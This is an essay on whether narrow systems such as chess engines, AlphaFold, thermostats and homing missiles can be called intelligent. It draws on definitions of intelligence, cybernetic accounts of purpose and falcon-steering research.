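# Can a Narrow System Be Intelligent? Task Skill, Generality and Self-Awareness in the Definition of Intelligence

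## What is in dispute when a narrow system is called intelligent?

A narrow system, or specialist, is a machine or program that performs one task, or a few related tasks, and cannot do others unless someone redesigns or retrains it. A general system, or generalist, performs many different kinds of task or can learn to. Engineers have built narrow systems that outperform every human at chess and at predicting the shapes of proteins, and people routinely call these systems artificial intelligence. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the word "intelligence" is accurate here.

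IBM's chess computer Deep Blue illustrates the disagreement. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Two Yale computer scientists, Drew McDermott and David Gelernter, wrote about it for the general press that month and came to different conclusions.

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called the machine a "little bit" intelligent. Deep Blue could win a game, but it could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. McDermott took breadth to be the essence of intelligence, so Deep Blue could not have much. But McDermott rejected the argument that it had none because it searched millions of move sequences "blindly", without understanding the position. Any worthwhile explanation of intelligence, McDermott argued, will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as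 a neuron understands nothing. A grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We would call that insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparing, but a computer that did the same thing step by step would look as blind as Deep Blue.

Gelernter would not go even that far. *how hard is chess* (1997), published in TIME magazine and written while the match was still level, compares the chess computer to a pocket calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when we see a calculator add, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind, not that the calculator has one. Gelernter draws the same conclusion about chess, though it is harder than arithmetic, and argues that an object that wants nothing, fears nothing and enjoys nothing has no more of a mind than a flowerpot, and that computers, unlike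 brains, cannot create an "I".

More skill would not have changed Gelernter's answer. In the same article, he allows that computers may one day be better than humans at nearly everything, but still holds that the gap between the two will never close. McDermott's complaint, by contrast, would weaken with every ability engineers added to the machine.

### Three claims in one word

When we call a person intelligent we usually claim several things at once, and we seldom need to separate them because in people they tend to come together. One is performance, meaning how well someone does a given task. Another is generality, the range of different tasks over which someone performs well. There is also awareness: the person understands what they are doing and is conscious of doing it. (Awareness is itself a bundle. A machine might monitor its own states, or contain a model of itself, without experiencing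 anything.)

In other cases, a person or machine has some of these properties without the others. Deep Blue had performance and almost nothing else. An ordinary adult who plays chess badly, cooks passably and picks up a new card game in an evening has generality without excelling at anything. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter accept that an intelligent agent may not be the best possible in any specific environment, particularly before it has had time to learn. A newborn baby presumably has experiences but can do very little. The future computer that Gelernter imagined would have performance and generality but no awareness.

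Much of the argument about narrow systems is about which of these properties intelligence requires. What may be called the task view holds that a system is intelligent at any task it succeeds at, so a chess engine is intelligent at chess. The adaptation view holds that intelligence is the ability to handle new tasks or acquire new skills, and that skills a system already has do not count. The awareness view holds that nothing is intelligent unless it understands what it does or is conscious of itself.

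The adaptation view differs somewhat from a demand for breadth. A computer loaded with a thousand specialist programs would cover a wide range of tasks but could not handle a task that none of them was written for. Many people conflate the two ideas, as McDermott's article does when it glosses breadth as the ability "to react creatively to a wide variety of situations".

### Five systems on which to test a definition

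Arguments about the meaning of a word are clearer with fixed examples. The five below range from a device that almost nobody calls intelligent to one that many people do.

| System | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature, and off again when the room is warm enough | Respond to anything except that one temperature |
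| Heat-seeking missile | Steers towards a source of infrared radiation, such as a jet engine, and corrects its course when the target turns | Take up any other kind of goal, or do better next time after a miss |
| Chess engine | Plays chess better than any human being | Play another game, or find a chessboard in a room |
| AlphaFold | Predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its amino acids, and in later versions how proteins fit together with other molecules | Hold a conversation, or run the laboratory experiment that would check a prediction |
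| General-purpose language model of 2026 | Converses, translates, writes and repairs software, does advanced mathematics, and attempts tasks that it meets for the first time in a written instruction | Act on the physical world without other machinery, or reliably separate what it has right from what it is guessing |

The thermostat is used to test whether a definition of intelligence is too broad. Some experts do accept it in part. The textbook chapter artint.info's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs, companies and countries. An agent there is simply something that acts in an environment, and it is judged only by its actions: "acting intelligently is being intelligent." However, Poole and Mackworth treat intelligence as a matter of degree, and the features they look for include learning from experience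 and flexibility when goals change. A thermostat has neither of these and only acts appropriately in its circumstances.

The chess engine and AlphaFold are harder to place, since each does something that takes a person years of training. They also differ in how they got their skill, which matters to the adaptation view. Deep Blue's programmers and the chess masters who advised them put in most of its chess knowledge by hand, while AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, although the finished program does not go on to learn anything else.

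Even the language model's place at the general end is open to argument. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, called such models narrow systems whose narrowness is hard to see because their scope is wider than that of any individual human mind. Goertzel preferred to call them "closed-scope", meaning that they could do many of the things people had already written about on the internet but could not carry what they had learned to really different contexts. The paper described the models of mid-2023, and newer ones no longer fail on many of its examples. The difference between a very large fixed range and an open-ended one still matters, because people who hold the adaptation view care whether a system's range is open-ended, not how large it is.

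### Narrow is not the same as weak

The vocabulary of narrow and general systems is fairly recent. Goertzel helped to spread the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, by using it as the title of a 2005 book, and later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article. "Narrow AI" was the contrasting term. Goertzel's practical test for a narrow system is whether a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change in the task or its setting. On his account, generality comes in degrees, and no real system has an unlimited amount of it. Humans, too, combine some breadth with a good deal of specialised machinery.

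"Narrow" and "general" describe how many things a system can do, while the older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" concern whether it has a mind. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would actually have a mind, and "weak AI" for the more modest idea that a computer can usefully simulate one.

Writers often merge the two pairs. A clear case is *Artificial intelligence*, an introductory guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in which narrow intelligence is "also known as Weak AI" and general intelligence belongs to machines that can perform many tasks and also "be cognitively aware of what they are doing". The guide's example of narrow intelligence is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and the same sentence adds that Alexa possesses no intelligence or self-awareness. So Alexa appears as an instance of a kind of intelligence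 and as a thing without any, within a few lines. (The guide's statement that all existing AI is narrow has also dated.)

If "general" is taken to mean "conscious", every new ability a program gains looks like a step towards a mind, and anyone who doubts that the program has a mind seems obliged to deny that it can do many things. Neither inference is sound. Gelernter's imagined computer would be general but weak, meaning that it would have no mind. A simple animal that does very little but can feel pain would be narrow and still have a mind.

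### How far the experts agree

Experts define intelligence in many different ways. In an exercise reported in 1986, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence and got two dozen somewhat different answers (Chollet 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). Two decades later, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions, 18 from reference works and collective statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

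All three claims appear in that collection. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", which a chess engine satisfies. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is the adaptation view, and a chess engine fails it. James Drever, another psychologist, wrote that intelligence is present where an individual "is aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". By that definition, whether a system is intelligent depends on what goes on inside it. Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, which doesn't help us decide whether a missile is intelligent.

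Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought the variety partly superficial. They found some common features among the definitions, namely that intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, that it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet points out that this sentence combines two ideas that most definitions state separately, skill at tasks ("achieve goals") and generality ("a wide range of environments"). It leaves out awareness. Legg and Hutter regard understanding as implicit because it helps an agent to succeed, but Gelernter would not accept understanding as a means to performance in place of awareness.

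*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents could select any number of criteria for intelligence. About 86% chose generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations, 83% chose adaptability, and 74% chose solving problems in a familiar domain, which is what specialists do. Consciousness, which respondents could define for themselves, got 35%. Respondents also picked which entities were intelligent from a list that included narrow systems for chess and protein structure. They picked chatbots built on language models more often than any other artificial system, but those chatbots still ranked between ants and amoebas. About 29% agreed that the language models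 of the time were intelligent.

That last number reflects opinions about models that are now two years old. The ranking of criteria is probably more durable, and it suggests that generality has the widest support and that a substantial minority support awareness. I would not conclude much more than that, because the sample was self-selected and mostly Western academics, and ticking a criterion as relevant is not the same as calling it necessary or sufficient. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish, and many of them stopped after the questions about their own background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to say exactly what they mean by "intelligence".

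### What makes one definition better than another

A survey can show how people use a word, but not how they should use it. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes common usage, from a working definition, which proposes a usage for some purpose. People can criticize a working definition even though no fact makes it true.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 was trying to define probability. He used the term explication for replacing an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one that works better. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes Carnap as saying that the question is whether a proposed solution "is more satisfactory than another one", since right and wrong do not apply. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists excluded them because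 a category without whales was more useful for biology. A good definition of intelligence might likewise exclude something people now call intelligent, or include something they don't.

Wang takes over Carnap's four criteria and applies them to intelligence:

- Closeness to ordinary use. The definition must fit a normal human being, must not make animal or machine intelligence impossible from the start, and should leave out things that most people would exclude, such as a program that sorts lists.
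- A sharp boundary. The definition should let us decide cases, or at least determine degrees. Wang warns against defining intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining those words first.
- Fruitfulness. Carnap wanted concepts that help in stating general laws. Wang, writing for people who build AI, wants a definition that guides research.
- Simplicity. Other things being equal, a simpler concept is easier to use.

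Each of the three views has a weakness. The task view draws the sharpest boundary, because anyone can count won games, but it does not easily exclude the list-sorting program and the thermostat. The awareness view matches a strong intuition about flowerpots and calculators, but it still needs a way to find out whether a given system has an "I". The adaptation view has the most support among researchers, but it is vague about how wide a "wide range of environments" must be. Chen counts heavy reliance on words like "broad" and "complex" as a sign of imprecision.

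Wang concedes that the criteria conflict and that researchers weight them differently. His own definition, which treats intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, was challenged over this weighting. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in their reply *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggested giving task success a slightly larger role, partly to bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. For example, we call a brilliant surgeon intelligent without checking how the surgeon copes with unfamiliar work.

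The philosopher Peter Strawson had a more basic objection to the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, he held that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the problem people had with the old one. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once the language improves. Strawson's point has some force for narrow systems. A person who asks whether a missile is intelligent may want to know whether it understands anything, and an exact score for hitting targets does not answer that question.

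Carnap's work on probability also suggests that looking for one best definition may be a mistake. He concluded that people had been using "probability" for two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen wants to avoid a similar split for intelligence, because comparing people with machines requires the word to mean the same thing for both. But if the split is real, McDermott and Gelernter were answering different questions about Deep Blue, and a single definition would have to leave one of them out.

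## Is a homing weapon intelligent?

A homing weapon is a torpedo, missile or bomb that detects its target and steers towards it without further help from whoever launched it. Among the five test systems, it belongs close to the thermostat because it responds to one kind of signal and has one kind of goal. People who would never call a thermostat intelligent hesitate over a missile because it chases something that is trying to escape, and armies encourage them by calling guided bombs "smart". The philosophical argument over such weapons began in 1943 and has mostly been about purpose. Purpose is not obviously the same as intelligence, but many people who watch a missile turn infer from its purpose that it is intelligent.

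### Sensor, error and correction

Every homing weapon goes through the same cycle many times a second. A sensor picks up something that the target emits or reflects, such as the noise of a ship's propellers, the heat of a jet engine or a radar echo. A circuit or computer calculates the difference between the weapon's present motion and the motion it should have, which is called the error signal. Motors then move the fins or the rudder to reduce the error, and the sensor takes a new reading. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a thermostat uses it to control temperature.

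Some guided weapons do not home in this sense. A satellite-guided bomb steers to a set of coordinates, so it misses a lorry that has driven away from them.

The simplest rule for a homing missile is to always point at the target. Against an aircraft crossing its path, this produces a long curve that ends up behind the target, often with a turn too tight for the missile to make. Most guided missiles instead use a rule called proportional navigation. Sailors know that if another ship gets closer while its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships are going to collide. Proportional navigation steers the missile to keep the target's bearing the same as it closes in.

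The rule concerns the line of sight, the imaginary straight line from the missile to its target:

turn rate of the missile = N × rotation rate of the line of sight

Suppose N, the navigation constant, is 3 and the line of sight is rotating at 2 degrees per second because the target is crossing from left to right. The missile then turns right at 6 degrees per second. As its nose swings ahead of the target, the line of sight rotates more slowly, and the missile turns more slowly too. Once the line stops rotating, the missile is on a collision course and flies straight until the target swerves.

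The missile turns N times as fast as the line of sight rotates, so the angle between its heading and that line changes at N − 1 times the line's rate of rotation. When N is 1, the angle never changes, and a missile that starts out pointed at the target stays pointed at it, as in the simple pointing rule. When N is below 2, the required acceleration grows without limit as the missile closes in. Large values of N magnify every error in measuring the rotation. Missile designers usually choose a value between 3 and 5. The rule needs no information about the target's speed or distance, which is a large part of its appeal.

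### A falcon with a missile's steering rule

Biologists have found the same rule in birds. Brighton, Thomas and Taylor (2017), in *Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons are described by the proportional navigation*, asked what controls a peregrine's flight in the last seconds of an attack. Earlier researchers had looked for geometrical patterns, such as the falcon keeping its prey on a constant compass bearing. In WGBH's *Peregrine Falcons Attack Like Missiles To Grab Prey Midair, Scientists Find* (2017), Graham Taylor accepts that this pattern holds very near the end but says "it doesn't tell you how the bird is actually controlling its flight".

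The team fitted eight captive peregrines with small cameras and with GPS receivers that logged their position five times a second. Three birds made 26 flights at a food lure that a falconer threw into the air. The other five made 35 flights at a lure towed by a small drone, whose pilot was told to make the lure swing unpredictably. After discarding poor recordings, the researchers had 55 attack passes to analyse, 33 at stationary targets and 22 at manoeuvring ones.

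For each pass, they simulated the path the bird would have flown under proportional navigation and under proportional pursuit, which turns the bird in proportion to the angle between its heading and its prey. The simulation used the bird's starting position and velocity, its speed throughout, and the target's track, while the rule generated all the turning. Each rule had one number that could be adjusted for each pass. The researchers counted a rule as successful if it reproduced at least the last two seconds of the attack with an average error below 1% of the distance flown. Proportional navigation succeeded in 46 of the 55 passes and proportional pursuit in 35. Where both succeeded, proportional navigation usually reproduced a longer stretch of the flight.

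The median best-fitting N was 2.6, and about two thirds of the values were below the range that missile designers use. Brighton and colleagues think this makes sense for a bird, which flies more slowly than a missile, probably measures the rotation less accurately, and reacts after a longer delay. The median is also close to 3, the value at which a pursuer would in theory hit a stationary target with the least steering effort.

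Studies of other birds have given more varied results. Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021) recorded captive-bred gyrfalcons on their first flights and found the same rule with a lower N, which gave slower turns and longer paths (*Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*). According to *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit*, a mixture of the two rules fits hawks best. Proportional navigation also fits the paths of pigeons steering for a gap between obstacles, which *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* compares with those of the falcons. The rule therefore describes how to reach a place, whether or not there is prey.

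The fact that missiles steer like falcons does not show that missiles are intelligent, even if falcons are. The equation covers only a few seconds of the falcon's life, and probably not the seconds for which anyone credits it with intelligence. When the same peregrines hunted live birds on their own initiative, they began some attacks with a dive from height and most with a level chase, and after a miss they usually came round again in a series of swoops. Nor does the equation show that the falcon is a mere mechanism, because it reproduces the path without showing how the bird's eyes and brain produce it. Brighton and colleagues call their model phenomenological for this reason. The result does show that nobody can tell a mind from a mechanism by the shape of an interception. Anyone who takes the task view, and so counts success at interception as intelligence, has to give the missile and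 the falcon credit on the same terms.

A steering rule can fit an animal's path well even if the assumed target is wrong, so the shape of the path does not even establish what the animal was aiming at. In *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points in dense aerial*, researchers studied hawks attacking swarms of bats. Proportional navigation fitted the 62 recorded attacks better than proportional pursuit did, assuming that each hawk was steering after the bat it finally grabbed at. When the researchers tested that assumption, they found no evidence that the bat's movements had influenced the hawk's steering.

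### The torpedo with a purpose

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were the first to argue at length that a homing weapon has a purpose of its own. Their paper came out of war work that Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one.

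In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then divided it repeatedly to form a tree. The table phrases each fork as a question.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active behaviour | Passive behaviour, as when a bird soars on rising air |
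| Can one interpret the activity as directed to a goal? | Purposeful, as when a person lifts a glass to drink | Purposeless, as with a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the activity while it goes on? | Feedback, or "teleological", as in a homing torpedo | Non-feedback, as when a snake strikes too fast to adjust |
| Does the object move to where the goal is going to be? | Predictive, as when a cat runs to cut off a mouse | Non-predictive, as when an amoeba follows a source |

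Predictive behaviour can be divided into orders of complexity. The cat predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a running animal must predict both the animal's path and the stone's, and archery is more complicated still.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, such as the torpedo touching the ship. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful just because people build them for a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but reaching the target is no part of how it works, and someone can just as well fire it at random. The target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful". If the target moves after firing, the torpedo changes course, while the gun's shell carries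 on as before.

The paper also shows how such behaviour goes wrong. If a machine that follows a moving light corrects too strongly, it overshoots, receives a larger error signal, overshoots further the other way, and swings in growing arcs until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, make very similar swings when they try to carry a glass of water to their mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This gave their comparison of animals and machines some scientific content beyond the shared vocabulary.

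The three never call the torpedo intelligent, and their classification puts it in the same group as an amoeba following a source. They expected a robot animal built with the technology of the time to have only "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. They come closest to discussing intelligence when they guess that humans may differ from other mammals in being capable of much higher orders of prediction, a measure on which a torpedo ranks low.

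Proportional navigation makes it hard to say even whether a missile predicts. A missile that uses it flies towards the place where the target is going to be, as the cat does, so an observer who looked only at its path would class it as predictive. Yet the missile never calculates a future position. It turns to cancel any rotation of its line of sight to the target, which puts it on a collision course. A classification that deliberately ignores the inside of a system cannot distinguish forecasting from a method that gives the same result without it. The difference matters if forecasting is part of what people mean by intelligence.

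### Whose goal is it?

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the paper's definitions were far too broad. Under its definition of behaviour, an object that stands perfectly still "behaves" whenever the things around it move. Its definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which has no definition, and in the ordinary sense of the word almost any two things are correlated. A stone that rolls downhill and comes to rest against a wall has reached a definite relation in space to the wall, so to rule it out one has to say that the wall was not the stone's goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without quietly relying on some human being's purpose. It is easy to suspect that we do this with a torpedo, because we know what the navy wanted.

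In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had criticised their account of purpose without offering another. Their main defence was that we judge the purposes of other people and animals from what they do, so if a machine's behaviour has the same observable features, a scientist has no good reason not to call that behaviour purposeful.

Taylor conceded in a rejoinder that the complaint was fair and gave an account of purposeful action. On this account, an act is purposeful if it happens because the agent wants something and believes the act will help bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. Someone whose chair collapses had believed it would hold, even if they had not thought about it. Nor do we always learn about purposes by observation, since people can know what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. Taylor also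 pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed much the same thesis in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

Taylor argues that a torpedo has a purpose only if it wants to reach the ship and believes that turning left will get it there. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that this defines purpose using two terms, belief and desire, that are also hard to define.

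The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), distinguishing between serving a purpose and having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it. A human pilot on board could serve the same purpose, but would also have his own, perhaps including staying alive. In Jonas's view, connecting a sensor to a motor is not enough for purpose, because an animal's perception and movement are also connected by need. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to go on existing, so its success matters to it, whereas a machine exists just as securely when it is switched off.

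Jonas's distinction fits homing weapons particularly well, since a missile that succeeds destroys itself. It is less clear that the distinction bears on intelligence. A general may plan a campaign brilliantly to serve somebody else's purpose, and an accountant with no personal stake in a company can still be clever about its taxes. But the general and the accountant have goals of their own in the rest of their lives, and Jonas would say that their ability to take on somebody else's depends on that. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) makes the related argument that people ascribe goals to machines only by reference to agents who make and use them, so a machine cannot serve as the model for explaining what a goal is.

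A last difficulty from this period is that people can pursue goals that do not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit this point to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who noted in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purpose requires signals from the goal, but a nonexistent Grail sends none. So either a knight who searches for it has no purpose, or purpose does not require such signals.

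Engineering can answer part of this difficulty. Cruise control, an example used in *The Things We Do*, holds a car at a speed the driver has set, say 65 miles per hour. The device measures the car's actual speed and compares it with the stored number, so its goal need not be an object that sends out signals. Feedback requires only a measurement of the present state and a standard to compare it with, and the standard can describe a situation that never comes about. The satellite-guided bomb has such a standard in its coordinates, but a simple heat-seeking missile has no description of an aircraft. It only follows heat, so pilots can divert it with burning flares. Following a flare is a mistake only by the standard of the people who fired the missile, since its mechanism is working as it always does.

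### Persistence and plasticity

Wimsatt observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor and Scheffler objected mainly to treating the system as a black box. Their objections leave open whether a better description of goal-directed behaviour, or a look at the mechanism behind it, would succeed where the 1943 definitions failed.

The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel settled on two signs of a goal-directed system. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the goal from many different starting points. A homing torpedo has both. If the noise of passing whales draws it aside, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone, and it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

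So does a marble in a bowl. Push it in any direction, from any point on the side, and it ends up at the bottom. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, follows Nagel's attempts to exclude such cases and finds a new counterexample for each of them:

- Require at least two independent variables to govern the system. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets the requirement.
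- Require two independent restoring forces. Put a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, and gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.
- Require the balance of forces to depend on how the system is built, as a steam engine's steady speed depends on the governor being connected to it. The marble's return also depends on how the bowl is built, since it stops if someone slices off the sides.

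The 1943 classification tree has a partial defence that its critics gave little credit. The tree divides only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, and a marble's behaviour is passive because the marble has no energy source of its own. A missile carries its own fuel, so its behaviour is active. But it seems odd that having a goal should depend on carrying an energy source. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without mentioning value, which is close to Jonas's complaint that nothing matters to a machine.

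Lee and McShea chose to stop looking for a definition and to measure the two signs instead. For persistence, take the proportion g of an entity's moves that bring it closer to the goal, and the proportion r that would do so if it moved at random. Persistence is then

(g − r) / (1 − r)

On a scale where random wandering scores 0 and perfect pursuit scores 1, a torpedo that made 90% of its moves towards the ship would score 0.8 if random movement would give 50%. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to path length against starting distance over many runs. An entity that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, and detours lower the score.

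Lee and McShea tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person who searched a metal plate with one finger for a hidden heat source, in 40 trials. The bacteria's persistence was about 0.04 over most of the channel, while the person's ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at short and moderate distances. The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, with 0.71 and 0.50 for two different goal lines against the person's 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the species because the set-ups were so different. The results suggest that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity can vary separately. They also make it hard to treat either number as a measure of intelligence, because nobody thinks the bacteria were more intelligent than the person.

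The measures do not determine which systems have goals, and Lee and McShea set no minimum score. The measures were designed for goals that stay roughly in place, so they suit a torpedo approaching an anchored ship better than a missile chasing a jet.

Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a field, something larger that it moves inside and that guides it wherever it is. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. A dung beetle keeps to a straight line at night by the light of the Milky Way, and loses its way if researchers block its view of the sky with a small shield. The mechanism inside the animal is necessary, but it is "blind" without the field. On this theory, the infrared radiation from a jet engine would be the missile's field, and a flare works by changing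 that field without affecting the missile's mechanism.

If all direction comes from outside, the missile is no different from the turtle in this respect, and one common reason for denying that the missile has a goal no longer holds. Babcock and McShea accept that the theory also makes the marble in the bowl minimally goal-directed. The theory therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to use goal-directedness to mark the boundary of intelligence.

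### What a thermostat believes

Taylor had held that purpose requires belief and desire, and assumed that machines of this kind lack both. Two later writers questioned that assumption. One was John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. He argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. The thermostat turns on the heating when it "believes" the room is too cold, but it has no beliefs about what heating is or about itself.

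McCarthy admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat. He used this simple case to show what ascribing beliefs to a machine involves. He considered it legitimate when it conveys the same sort of information about the machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs may be the only practical way to talk about a complicated program whose inner state we only partly know.

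The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general theory on the same thought. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design if we assume it works as intended, or by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance. A chess computer's opponent cannot trace its electrical currents or lines of code during a game, but can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win and sees the obvious threats. Dennett held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it "wants to stay where it is" adds nothing to what we already knew. Dennett thought that a thermostat and a person differ enormously, but only in degree, and that there is no single step at which a device becomes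 a real believer.

The method works for a missile. If we assume that it wants to hit the aircraft and believes that the aircraft is where the heat is, we can predict that it will turn when the pilot turns and that it will go for a flare. But the method works for too many things, and Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, proposed a way to limit it. Under his unity condition, explaining a range of behaviour by beliefs and desires is justified only if no single, simpler mechanism explains the whole range. A hungry fox might dig under one fence, jump another, and wait behind a hedge until the farmer leaves. The muscle movements have little in common and no one reflex explains them all, but each is a way to get at the hens, so an explanation that mentions the goal picks out a pattern that we would otherwise miss. A thermostat does not meet the condition, because one strip of metal that bends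 with temperature explains all of its behaviour.

A simple heat-seeking missile fails the unity condition because the same equation with the same N gives its response whether the target climbs, dives or turns, or a gust pushes the missile sideways. Someone who knows the equation learns nothing more from hearing that the missile wants to hit the aircraft, and can better predict odd cases, such as what it will do with two heat sources side by side. The answer is less clear for newer seekers. Some form an image of the target and use its shape to reject flares, and some continue along the predicted path when they lose sight of it. With each added mechanism, "it is after the aircraft" covers more behaviour that no single part explains. At some point the phrase starts to help explain what the missile does, but the condition does not specify exactly where, and the answer depends on how finely one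 counts mechanisms, since a determined critic could count the fox's whole brain as one.

The falcon shows that the unity condition applies to stretches of behaviour as well as to whole creatures. A single equation fits the last few seconds of its flight about as well as it fits a missile's, and for those seconds talking about what the falcon wants may be just as pointless. The missile's behaviour is limited to those few seconds, but over a day the falcon dives, chases, swoops, breaks off and perches, and no steering rule explains why it does one and not another.

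The homing weapon is goal-directed, and in the 1943 sense it has a purpose, though if Jonas is right, that purpose comes from people. Having a goal or a purpose doesn't bring it much closer to being intelligent. Chasing a target takes very little machinery, and the weapon seems cunning largely because we know how hard a person would have to think to do the same.

### The missile beside the spam filter and the chess engine

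Many narrow systems that people do call intelligent are software. We can understand each one better by asking what its developers fixed in advance, what it computes as it runs, and what it has learned.

| System | Fixed in advance | Searched for while running | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple heat-seeking missile | The steering rule, the value of N, the kind of signal it follows | Nothing beyond the heat source | Nothing |
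| Typical spam filter | The two categories, spam and not spam, and the method of learning | Nothing: a message goes in and a label comes out | Which words, links and senders tend to go with spam |
| Chess engine | The rules of chess and the aim of winning | Sequences of possible future moves | Little in Deep Blue; how to judge a position in most current engines |

The missile and the spam filter have almost opposite strengths. The filter learns during training, when its errors on labelled messages adjust its settings. While it sorts a message, though, it has no goal in the sense of Rosenblueth and colleagues because, like the gun, it gets no feedback on the outcome in time to correct itself. The missile corrects itself constantly but does not learn, so the thousandth one built is no better at interception than the first.

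A chess engine passes more of the tests in this section than either. It can reach checkmate from a vast number of positions, which is plasticity, and it finds a new route when the opponent blocks its plan, which is persistence. Lee and McShea's measures can cover this kind of goal because in principle they apply to movement through any set of states, such as the temperatures of a house, and not just through space. The engine also forecasts in the full sense, which proportional navigation does not. It generates possible future positions, including those that follow the opponent's best replies, and picks its move by comparing them.

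It is less clear how the unity condition applies to the chess engine. The engine generates the possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. This method takes only a few sentences to describe and looks like one mechanism. But the description includes a goal and a comparison of ways to reach it, so it explains how the engine has aims, whereas a description of a bending metal strip replaces talk of aims. This seems a fair reason to consider the chess engine a more serious candidate than the missile, although it too can do only one thing.

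Unlike the chess engine, the missile has a body. Pickering contrasts the early cybernetic picture of the brain, as an organ connected to the world through feedback loops, with the symbolic AI of the 1950s, which treated thinking as closer to calculation. On the cybernetic picture, a missile might seem the better model of a mind because it senses, moves and copes with wind. McDermott's complaint that Deep Blue could not pick up a chess piece gives a similar reason to favor the missile.

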